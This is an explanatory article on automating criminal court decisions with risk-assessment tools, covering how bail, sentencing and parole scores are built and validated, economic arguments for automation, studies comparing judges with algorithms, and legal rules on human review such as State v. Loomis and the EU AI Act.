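# Automating criminal court decisions to save money, and what happens to human review

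## Which court decisions are automated, and where humans review them

A criminal court may make many decisions about a defendant, from whether to keep them in jail after an arrest to whether to let them out of prison early, sometimes decades later. Automation here means that a formula or computer program supplies part or all of such a decision. The tools range from programs that summarise case files to scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Officials usually say they adopt these tools for consistency, speed and lower cost.

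In the United States, such scores are common at the bail stage. Close to two-thirds of jurisdictions in a 2019 survey used one, according to the *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organisation that helps courts adopt them. In October 2026, the judges of England and Wales announced a policy that AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making", in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). People disagree about how much to automate. Some would automate whatever a machine can decide more cheaply, others would give judges a tool and leave them the decision, and others want the law to guarantee every defendant a human judge.

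### From arrest to appeal

This section follows a hypothetical man arrested for a minor theft. His case combines steps from several legal systems because the examples of models in use come from different places.

The first decision is bail, which determines whether a defendant goes home before trial and on what terms, such as a promise to return, a payment, or supervision. Kentucky's courts run their own pretrial service, and *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), written by one of its executives, describes what staff do within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail. One employee enters the police citation and interviews the defendant, and another calculates his risk scores. If his charge and scores meet criteria that the state's Supreme Court has approved, the staff release him without calling a judge. Otherwise, they call a judge and send her the citation, his criminal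 record from inside and outside the state, and a report with the scores and a recommendation, and she makes the final decision.

Next, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect, and with what. Models are rarer at this stage. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a machine-learning model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to choose which arrestees could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution, according to a Greek opinion article, Dnews' *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν*.

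The defendant then pleads guilty or not guilty. A risk score can affect this plea indirectly. It may have helped put the defendant in jail before trial, and a defendant in jail has a reason to plead guilty that one on bail lacks, which is to go home. For some minor offences in England and Wales, Parliament has also provided for automatic online conviction, which requires only a guilty plea on a website.

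If a defendant pleads not guilty, a judge, a bench of magistrates or a jury hears the evidence and gives the verdict. The courts service of England and Wales, HMCTS (2026), is exploring software for supporting tasks, namely transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. A summary that leaves out a fact can still influence a verdict, though a judge who doubts the summary can check the case file.

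After a conviction, the judge chooses the sentence. In some American courts, the judge sees a risk score first. COMPAS, sold by the company Equivant, is a prominent tool for producing these scores. If the sentence is prison, a parole board may later consider releasing the defendant early, and many boards see a risk score too. The defendant can also appeal, which means asking a higher court to correct a decision. Depending on the legal system and the decision, the defendant may have a right to be heard or may need permission first.

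Human review can happen at any of these stages. It means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines the individual case, before or after the decision. The Kentucky employee who calculates the man's score looks closely at his record, but this isn't human review because she cannot release him if the score is too high. A judge who signs fifty orders without reading them isn't reviewing them either, even though she has the power to change them.

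### Four degrees of automation

In the lightest form of automation, a program helps with a task but does not make the decision. In June 2026 the UK government announced a trial of AI assistants for the Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the tools will summarise documents, research precedents and identify cases that are ready for trial, and the Ministry of Justice insists that AI will play no role in judicial decision-making. Identifying cases that are ready for trial is closer to a decision than the ministry's description suggests, because it can affect who waits and for how long. As a safeguard, the judiciary requires judges to verify and approve every AI output they use in their work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

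A score or recommendation goes further because it bears on the question the judge has to answer. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing that identifies lower-risk offenders and recommends diverting them from prison. The judge may follow the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, counts Virginia among the places where overrides are frequent.

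The third degree is a default, an outcome that takes effect by itself and stands unless someone objects. Kentucky's release protocol comes close. Between 2013 and 2017, the state moved from having judges decide bail for everyone to automatically releasing people with low scores and certain misdemeanour charges, with judges deciding the rest (Albright, 2025). The scheme still runs under a new name, and it also covers moderate-risk people and some of the least serious felonies, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page. No judge approves the release, which holds unless a court later changes its terms.

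Full automation means a legally binding outcome with no person examining the individual case. Louisiana's parole system comes closest. The state's corrections department scores prisoners with a tool called TIGER, and under a law that took effect in August 2024, a moderate or high score by itself bars a prisoner from a parole hearing. ProPublica, in an April 2025 investigation with Verite News, put the number of people with such scores at about 13,000, nearly half the state's prisoners, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible. One of them, Calvin Alexander, was 70, nearly blind, and had a clean disciplinary record as his hearing approached. Two months before it, officials wrote to tell him he no longer qualified. Staff still enter the data and post the letters, but nobody with the power to grant him a hearing considers his case.

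Three years before the law changed, Alonzo Allen went before the same board with the same score and a similar record. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, his warden spoke for him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. The two men's cases differed because of a rule about what follows from a score. Whether a tool fully automates a decision or only aids it therefore depends on the legal effect of its output, not on how sophisticated the tool is.

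Which errors escape human review also depends on which outcome is automated. In Kentucky, a good score releases a person automatically and a bad one sends the case to a judge, so the mistakes no judge sees are mistaken releases. In Louisiana, a good score only gets the prisoner a hearing, while a bad one closes the case, so the unreviewed mistakes all harm prisoners who are wrongly denied a hearing.

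### How a risk score is built

A risk assessment instrument is a formula or model that turns facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of missing court or reoffending. In its usual form the arithmetic is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (wₙ × xₙ)

Each x is a fact, such as whether the defendant has a pending charge, and each w is the number of points for that fact.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky uses, relies on nine facts covering the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, and past convictions, jail or prison sentences and missed court dates. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains how these facts produce three separate totals. Four facts count towards the total for missing court, seven towards the total for a new arrest, and five towards the total for a new violent arrest. For example, a missed hearing in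 the past two years counts towards both of the first two totals, but age counts only towards the second of them. Staff convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the third to a yes-or-no "violence flag". The formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

Local officials choose the cut-offs that turn a defendant's scores into a recommendation. Each area that adopts the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) first draws up a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the scores for missing court run down one side, the scores for new criminal activity run along the other, and each cell holds a risk level from 1 to 5. The lowest score for missing court leads to level 1, the highest to level 5, and a violence flag moves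 the defendant up a level. Another city could make a different recommendation for a defendant with the same scores.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most instruments in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas. None of these tools is artificial intelligence in the current sense of the phrase. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, whose owner publishes little about it, found something close to a simple weighted sum. In machine learning, by contrast, a computer tries many versions of a formula on past cases and keeps the one with the smallest error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example in bail, sentencing and parole, at Pennsylvania's parole board. (Durham's tool falls outside that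 field because it belonged to the police.) They suggest that courts gain little from the newer methods because the inputs are so few: age, record, pending charges, perhaps a job. The formulas also have little in common with ChatGPT, which Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used in 2023 to write part of a judgment, according to Legal Cheek.

### How well the scores predict

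The simplest measure of a prediction tool is the share of its predictions that turn out right, but this measure is misleading. If fewer than 5 in 100 defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 percent of the time, yet it is useless because it never identifies the defendants who do.

Researchers therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), named for a graph of a tool's hits against its false alarms at every possible cut-off. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* explains the AUC as the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or face a new arrest than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1.

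*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) is the main review of pretrial tools. It covers 11 studies of six instruments, drawn from the literature up to the end of 2018. The AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and Desmarais and colleagues rate most of these results as good to excellent. At those values, if we pair a defendant who had the predicted outcome with one who didn't, the tools rank roughly 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs the wrong way round. Sentencing tools do about as well, with values from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

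Even a respectable AUC shows only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. A tool could rank every defendant correctly and still estimate everyone's risk at twice the true level. To rule that out, researchers have to check calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the people it gives a 10 percent chance of reoffending will reoffend. Very few studies report calibration. "Reoffending" in these studies usually means a new arrest or conviction, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. Missed court dates are a cleaner measure because the court itself records them.

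### Prediction, decision and automation bias

Even an accurate risk score doesn't determine whether a defendant should be jailed. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that an arrested man has a 35 percent chance of missing court. If the court treats 35 percent as high risk, it will jail many people who would have come back, but if it sets a higher threshold, it will release more who won't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative because it depends on which mistake a society minds more, which data can't settle. At sentencing, the score determines even less of the decision, because the judge also has to consider punishment and deterrence. Scores also describe groups, not individuals. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER may predict that 40 in 100 people will reoffend without showing which 40.

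Some lawyers conclude that a score should never settle a question of liberty. India's former chief justice D.Y. Chandrachud took that view of bail, as Jha reported in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*. The PSA's own backers seem to have assumed that a human would decide. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation wrote in its fact sheet, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, that "the final decision will always be made by a judge". Kentucky's automatic releases show how easily a legislature or a court can use the same instrument in a procedure without a judge's decision.

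Where a judge does decide, the worry is automation bias, which means following a machine's output without the checking that the case calls for, including when the output is wrong. People often confuse it with reasonable reliance. Suppose court records wrongly show that the man missed a hearing last year, and this has raised his PSA score. A judge who follows the score although the file contains proof that he attended is showing automation bias. A judge who reads the file, finds nothing in it against the score and follows the recommendation is relying on the tool reasonably, even if she agrees with it nine times in ten. The opposite failing is distrust, in which a judge disregards every score because she dislikes formulas and so loses the information that good scores could have given her.

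How often judges agree with a tool does not show how carefully they review its output. A judge may agree often because the tool is good and the judge has checked it carefully, or because the judge is lazy and accepts the output of a bad tool. Frequent overrides may come from careful reading or from prejudice. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to know how judges behave when the tool is wrong, or when the file contains something that the formula leaves out.

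### What "cost" covers

People who argue about automation use "cost" to mean several things. One is the time of judges, lawyers and staff. UK ministers hope that the Crown Court assistants will save thousands of hours of preparation. Another is delay, and the same ministers want to shorten the queue of cases awaiting trial. A third is the use of jail and prison places. Kentucky's counties spend an average of $3.4 million a year each on running their jails, about a sixth of the budget in most counties, according to The Bail Project, which campaigns against cash bail. Economists would also count the harm done by wrong decisions, which they call error cost, alongside the direct cost of reaching a decision.

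Holding fewer parole hearings can save a parole board money but increase spending on prisons. The senator behind Louisiana's parole law said he wanted the system to run more efficiently, and the board now has less to do. A later ProPublica report found that it held 1,785 hearings in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office and 714 in his first two years. But a state prison place costs about $37,000 a year and parole supervision about $2,200, so each prisoner the board would have released costs the state nearly $35,000 more for every additional year in prison. The number of such prisoners is harder to estimate. The board's director attributes part of the drop in hearings to an earlier reform, which had already released many of the easier cases.

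## The argument for automating court decisions to save money

The economic argument for automation is that a court should use the procedure that costs society least, counting both the expense of running it and the harm from its mistakes. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, set out the underlying theory in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). His reasoning applies to a program as readily as to a jury or a written hearing, though he wasn't writing about computers.

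### When a cheaper procedure is the better one

Posner's test compares procedures by a single sum:

C = D + pL

Here C is the expected total cost of deciding one case. D is the direct cost, such as the time of judges, staff and lawyers and the price of software. The probability that the decision is wrong is p, and L is the loss that a wrong decision causes to the defendant and everyone else. Multiplying p by L gives the expected error cost, which is the harm from mistakes averaged over many cases. The best procedure has the lowest C.

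A program beats a judge on this test when

D(judge) − D(program) > [p(program) − p(judge)] × L

The left side is the saving on each case, and the right side is the harm from any additional mistakes the program makes. Suppose a hearing costs $300 and a program's decision costs $20, so automation saves $280 a case. If a mistake does $700 of harm, as a wrongful fine might, the program can make 40 more mistakes per 100 cases than the judge and still break even. If a mistake does $28,000 of harm, as a wrongful spell in jail might, one more mistake per 100 cases cancels the saving.

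Supporters of automation therefore need different evidence for different decisions. For minor offences, they can accept a program that makes mistakes somewhat more often than a judge, because a hearing is expensive compared with what is at stake. For bail, sentencing and parole, where the stakes are much greater than the cost of a hearing, they have to show that the program makes mistakes about as rarely as a judge. A program that makes fewer mistakes than a judge could meet this standard even if it saved no court time.

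For bail, the formula needs a separate p and L for each kind of mistake, because needless detention and mistaken release harm different people by different amounts.

The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court disagreed. It weighed his private interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take. These correspond roughly to L, p and D, although the Court put no numbers on them and said that expense alone could not settle the matter.

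*Mathews* shows that a government's expense can count against giving someone a hearing. But Eldridge could still have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won, while a defendant cannot recover three weeks spent in jail. The Court also declined, in *Medina v. California* (1992), to use the *Mathews* balancing test to judge a state's rules of criminal procedure.

A supporter who wants to justify a program that decides criminal cases using Posner's formula has to make several claims about real courts. These are that human judging is expensive and scarce, that the resulting delay is itself an injustice, that judges are inconsistent, and that a model can match or beat them. If all this is true, a court can save money without making more errors.

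### Scarce judges and long queues

The Crown Court of England and Wales is a current example of scarcity. The retired judge Sir Brian Leveson reported in his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) that it had nearly 80,000 open cases in September 2025, more than double the number in 2019. The worst-affected courts were scheduling trials for 2030. When ministers announced their response in December 2025, they projected a backlog of about 100,000 cases by 2028 if nothing changed.

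Leveson calls chronic underfunding the most significant cause. The Ministry of Justice's day-to-day spending for 2025/26 was set to be 14 percent lower in real terms than in 2007/08, and court buildings need £1.3 billion of repairs. An opponent of automation can reply that a state that has underfunded its courts should pay for more judges before it replaces them. In the formula, a high D may reflect a government's past choices as much as the nature of judging.

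Leveson agrees that the courts need more money, but he writes that "money is not the only cause of the crisis". Criminal law and procedure have become more complicated, partly through protections for defendants and vulnerable witnesses that he considers valuable. Phones and other devices produce vast amounts of material that somebody has to analyse and present. Violent and sexual offences make up more of the caseload, and trials have grown longer. The pandemic and a barristers' strike added to a queue that the courts no longer had the capacity to absorb. He concludes that more money alone cannot fix the problem quickly enough, if at all. Solicitors and barristers are leaving criminal practice, and training others takes time.

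The queue also causes harm. Victims drop out of cases to move on with their lives. Some defendants who might have pleaded guilty early now wait, hoping the witnesses will give up. Delay therefore raises C both because waiting burdens people and because lost evidence makes the court more likely to reach the wrong result. A fast procedure that makes a few more mistakes of its own could, in principle, still leave fewer wrong outcomes overall.

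However, few of the delays Leveson describes come from making the decision itself. A court with a program that could give a verdict in a second would still have to wait for the police to search a phone, for the prosecution to disclose its material, and for a van to bring the defendant from a distant prison. Automation could remove even less delay from bail decisions. Kentucky's pretrial staff already do their part within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail.

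Leveson's own proposals for AI follow this pattern, lowering the direct cost while people go on making the decisions. He wants AI to support prosecutors' charging decisions, summarise lists of evidence, transcribe hearings and help schedule cases. He would let it interpret at preliminary hearings when interpreters are scarce, but not at trials or sentencing. Researchers have only begun to measure how much time such help saves, for example with JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistani judges.

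Leveson's main structural proposal has more in common with Posner's reasoning, although it involves no machine. A judge and two magistrates would try cases likely to lead to three years in prison or less, without a jury. Leveson says the need to save money did not drive his recommendations, but he asks whether jury trial is proportionate for offences that are not the most serious. A supporter of automation asks the same question about using a judge. Leveson's answer does not settle that question, because he is confident that his new bench would be as fair as a jury, and a supporter of automation still has to show that a program would be as fair.

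### Inconsistent judges

Judges do not always decide similar cases alike, which gives a program more to improve on. Shima Baughman reports in *Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2017) that some American counties release fewer than 5 percent of defendants before trial while others release more than 90 percent, even for the same types of crime in similar neighbourhoods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. Other research suggests that some judges commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to decide a case one way after a run of decisions the other way, regardless of the case's merits.

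Judges may also use less of the file than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best explained the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A later study of records from two British courts had similar results. A supporter of automation may argue that if a judge relies on two factors in practice, the public need not pay her to do so, because a program could apply the same rule for almost nothing and without fatigue.

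A program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, but that answer can still be wrong. A formula with a wrong weight repeats the error in every case that the weight affects. Simple rules of thumb can also be surprisingly accurate, so a judge who uses one isn't necessarily judging badly.

Judges can also disagree without either of them making a mistake. Lenient and severe judges may differ only over which kind of error they consider worse, and a program would remove that difference by applying one official's preference to everybody. To show that judges make errors, researchers have to look at what happened to the defendants.

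### A simulation with New York's bail cases

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt. It uses records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on whether to release the defendant before trial. Bail suited the study better than sentencing would have, because the law requires judges to base bail decisions only on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released.

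Their program used a machine-learning method called gradient-boosted trees. The method builds a series of decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by yes-or-no questions about recorded facts. Each new tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The program combines the trees' results into one estimate of the defendant's risk.

Testing this program against judges was harder than building it, because the records show whether released defendants came back to court, but nobody can know what jailed defendants would have done. A judge may have jailed a defendant because of something the records leave out, such as a threat he made in the courtroom, so the researchers couldn't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record.

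Kleinberg and colleagues got around this because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a given courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar groups of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, have the program pick the 10 riskiest to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. They know how everyone in both groups behaved, so they can tell whether the program or the strict judge chose better. They couldn't make this comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they simulated the results under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

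The program chose whom to jail better than the judges did. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest group. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. This suggests that part of the problem was noise, because the second model kept the judges' general habits but dropped their reactions to irrelevant details of the day.

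Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if the program had made the decisions, the city could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as before, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court. About 15 in 100 released defendants in these records missed court, and a 24.7 percent cut would lower that to about 11. The program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

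These figures come from simulations of replacing judges. No court released or jailed anyone on the program's advice. The simulations assume that the program's decision would be final in every case and that police, prosecutors and defendants would behave as they did before. But prosecutors might, for example, file different charges if they knew which ones triggered detention.

The result also comes from one sophisticated model, while most tools in American courts are simple formulas. These have a weaker record against judges. In data from a field experiment, the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did, and a rougher simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool found less imprisonment but slightly more reoffending. Laboratory comparisons are also mixed. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people sometimes matched the algorithms and sometimes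 did worse, and the best human results came from an experiment that told participants after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and unlike the participants, they don't work from a short list of relevant facts, away from the distractions of a courtroom.

### How many judges make mistakes

A New York judge could defend herself against Kleinberg and colleagues by saying that she knew things the records didn't show, or that she deliberately gave young defendants a second chance. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test that allows for both defenses. A judge fails it only if no combination of preferences and private information would make her decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

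For example, suppose 40 percent of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, while at most 15 percent of the people she jails from another group would have missed court if released. Rambachan can work out that upper limit from the results of more lenient judges. If the groups don't differ in any way that should affect how much she minds a missed hearing, no consistent policy explains both choices, so she has misjudged the risk of at least one group.

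Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the same New York records. At least 20 percent of them, or five judges, made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. The share rose to 32 percent when the researchers let the judges' preferences depend on the defendant's race and on whether the charge was a felony. Courthouse News reported the 32 percent figure in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64 percent of the judges failed the test.

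The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest-risk or highest-risk fifth, most of them Black, and the test found no mistakes in the middle. These percentages are minimums, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. But a judge can also fail unfairly if the test leaves out something she legitimately cares about. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the records don't include.

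The test supports replacing some decisions more clearly than replacing all of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a statistical rule beat the judges when it took over only the cases in which they made systematic mistakes. When the rule took over every decision, the results depended on how much weight a policymaker gave to avoiding a needless detention. Even among judges who had failed the test, Rambachan and Ludwig found that full replacement brought no improvement or made matters worse when that weight fell in a middle range, from 0.3 to 0.8 on their scale. Full replacement helped at most other weights.

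Supporters of full automation can argue against the natural compromise of letting a program decide and a judge override it when it seems wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they did, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. A court that wanted only accurate predictions might therefore let very few judges override the program.

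Rambachan and Ludwig don't recommend replacing judges. They call full obedience to the program a thought exercise and expect judges to remain "the final deciders". Their records predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail. If a legislature did want to automate decisions based on their findings, the best candidates would be the least and most risky defendants. The program would release the least risky, but it would jail the most risky with no judge involved, and a mistake there would harm the defendant far more.

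### The $78 billion estimate

Baughman goes further than the prediction studies and estimates that better bail decisions could save the United States about $78 billion. Her data cover more than 130,000 felony cases from the 75 largest counties between 1990 and 2006. For each defendant, she estimated the chance of a new arrest for each of 16 types of felony and multiplied it by a dollar cost for that crime, which for murder ranged from $4.6 million to $18.8 million. She added the costs of missed hearings, undetected crimes and supervision, and compared the total with the cost of keeping the defendant in jail.

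On average, jailing a defendant cost $40,300 and releasing one cost $19,500. Half of the detentions that judges ordered cost more than they saved. Baughman then tried a rule simple enough for a clerk to apply: jail everyone aged 24 or under who was arrested for a violent felony, and release everyone else. It would have cut the share of defendants in jail from 38 percent to 10 percent and saved $7,624 per defendant. Multiplying that saving by the number of arrests gives the $78 billion.

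Much of this sum would never appear in a government's budget. Baughman's daily costs of detention total roughly $330, of which about $83 is for running the jail. The rest includes lost wages, strain on relationships, the risk of sexual assault and lost taxes. Posner's L should include these harms, but a finance minister can't spend the savings from avoiding them. Some of the prices are also questionable. Baughman values freedom at about $11 a day, based on a study of how much bail defendants would pay to get out. People with little money can't offer much for their freedom, so this method understates the harm of jailing them.

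The total is doubtful too. Dividing $78 billion by $7,624 gives about 10.2 million arrests, close to the number of arrests of all kinds in the United States in a year. But Baughman says she multiplied by the number of felony arrests, which is far lower. She also doesn't make clear what period the total covers, though in one place she says judges could have saved this much over the past decade.

She acknowledges the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate assumes that judges had no useful information beyond what the survey recorded. If the people they jailed were more dangerous than their records suggested, releasing them under the rule would shrink or eliminate the savings. The estimate also treats release as a yes-or-no decision, although an ankle monitor or a restraining order may have kept some of the defendants in her data out of trouble. And it assumes that prosecutors wouldn't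 respond by charging more young people with violent felonies.

Even if we accept all of this, the estimate mainly supports releasing more people. By Baughman's figures, releasing every defendant would have saved $6,283 per case compared with what judges did, which is more than four-fifths of the saving from her rule. Using the rule to choose whom to jail would have saved only another $1,341 per case. Judges could achieve most of the saving by releasing more defendants, without a formula, and Baughman intends her model to guide judges rather than replace them.

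Her prices also show that a bail court could gain little from cheaper hearings alone. The detentions that failed her test cost an average of about $30,000 more than they saved. A program that saved $280 a hearing, as in the earlier example, would lose all of those savings if it added one such detention in every 100 cases.

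## The argument for giving judges a tool but leaving them the decision

Most courts and legislatures that allow these tools use them as advice and leave the decision to a named person. Even the researchers whose figures best support automation, such as Baughman, Rambachan and Ludwig, expect judges to keep making the decisions. People who hold this position can accept that a formula predicts better than a judge on average, but they deny that this is enough to decide what happens to a particular defendant.

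### What the judge adds

Judges see facts that the model lacks. If a defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital, the Public Safety Assessment gives him the same points as a man who fled. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't register, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading American case on risk scores at sentencing. The department also warns that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence, which a judge can see from his file.

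A judge can also answer for the decision. She explains her reasoning in open court, and in Wisconsin a higher court can overturn a sentence if she hasn't. The person who chose a formula's weights is not in the courtroom and may work for a company that refuses to disclose the weights.

The third reason is that the judge and the tool may correct each other's errors. The tool can steady a judge who reacts too strongly to the current charge, and the judge can catch a wrong entry in the record. But when the tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation, each override either fixes a mistake or makes one, so the judge improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are right. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and the judge overrides it in 10. If 8 of her overrides are right, the errors drop from 20 to 14. If only 2 are right, the errors rise to 26. A judge who overrode at random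 would be right about 2 times in 10, and less often with a more accurate tool. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which suggests that getting more than half of overrides right is hard.

### How rules require a human decision

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) covers 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. The best known is the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious. Fourteen others stress that officials must keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining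 seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other evidence.

A restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest rule to satisfy, because an agency can nominally comply by having someone approve every output. A duty to preserve discretion guarantees the judge's right to disagree, but she may never look closely enough to find a reason to. Only the requirement that review be "meaningful" addresses its quality, and Green found that none of the documents define that standard precisely.

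### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, on a scale of one to ten, for his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending. All three were high. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

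The prosecutor asked the judge to take the scores into account anyway, and the judge did. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process (roughly, the right to fair procedures) in three ways.

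Loomis's first complaint was that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his past arrests, so he could correct a wrong answer or argue that other evidence undermined the score. But he still had no way to show that the formula itself was wrong, for example because it gave too much weight to early arrests.

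He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had decided the outcome, but said that as one factor among several, it gave the judge more information for fitting the sentence to the person.

Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored sex would therefore misjudge both. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on his sex. The court did not rule on whether his right to equal protection, a separate constitutional guarantee against discrimination, had been violated, because Loomis hadn't made that claim.

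No justice dissented, but the court attached conditions to the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, a judge may use the score to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, assess whether supervision would be safe, and set its terms. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe has usually concluded that the offender should be imprisoned.

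The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin, and officials must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.
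- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Two justices' separate opinions show how unsettled the ruling was. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack thought her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely on" interchangeably, so she wrote that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would also have given appeal courts something to examine.

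The weakest part of the decision is its account of how the score affected Loomis's sentence. The Supreme Court concluded that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight", largely because, when he refused to resentence Loomis at a later hearing, he said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. At the original hearing, however, he had cited the score as a reason for refusing probation. The transcript also contained his other reasons, but no one could check what he would have done without seeing the score, and he may not have known himself.

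### The European Union's rules for courts

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tool before it reaches a judge. Its list of high-risk uses, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. High-risk tools are legal, but both the company that supplies one and the court that uses it take on extra duties. *Recital 61*, an explanatory passage, adds that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

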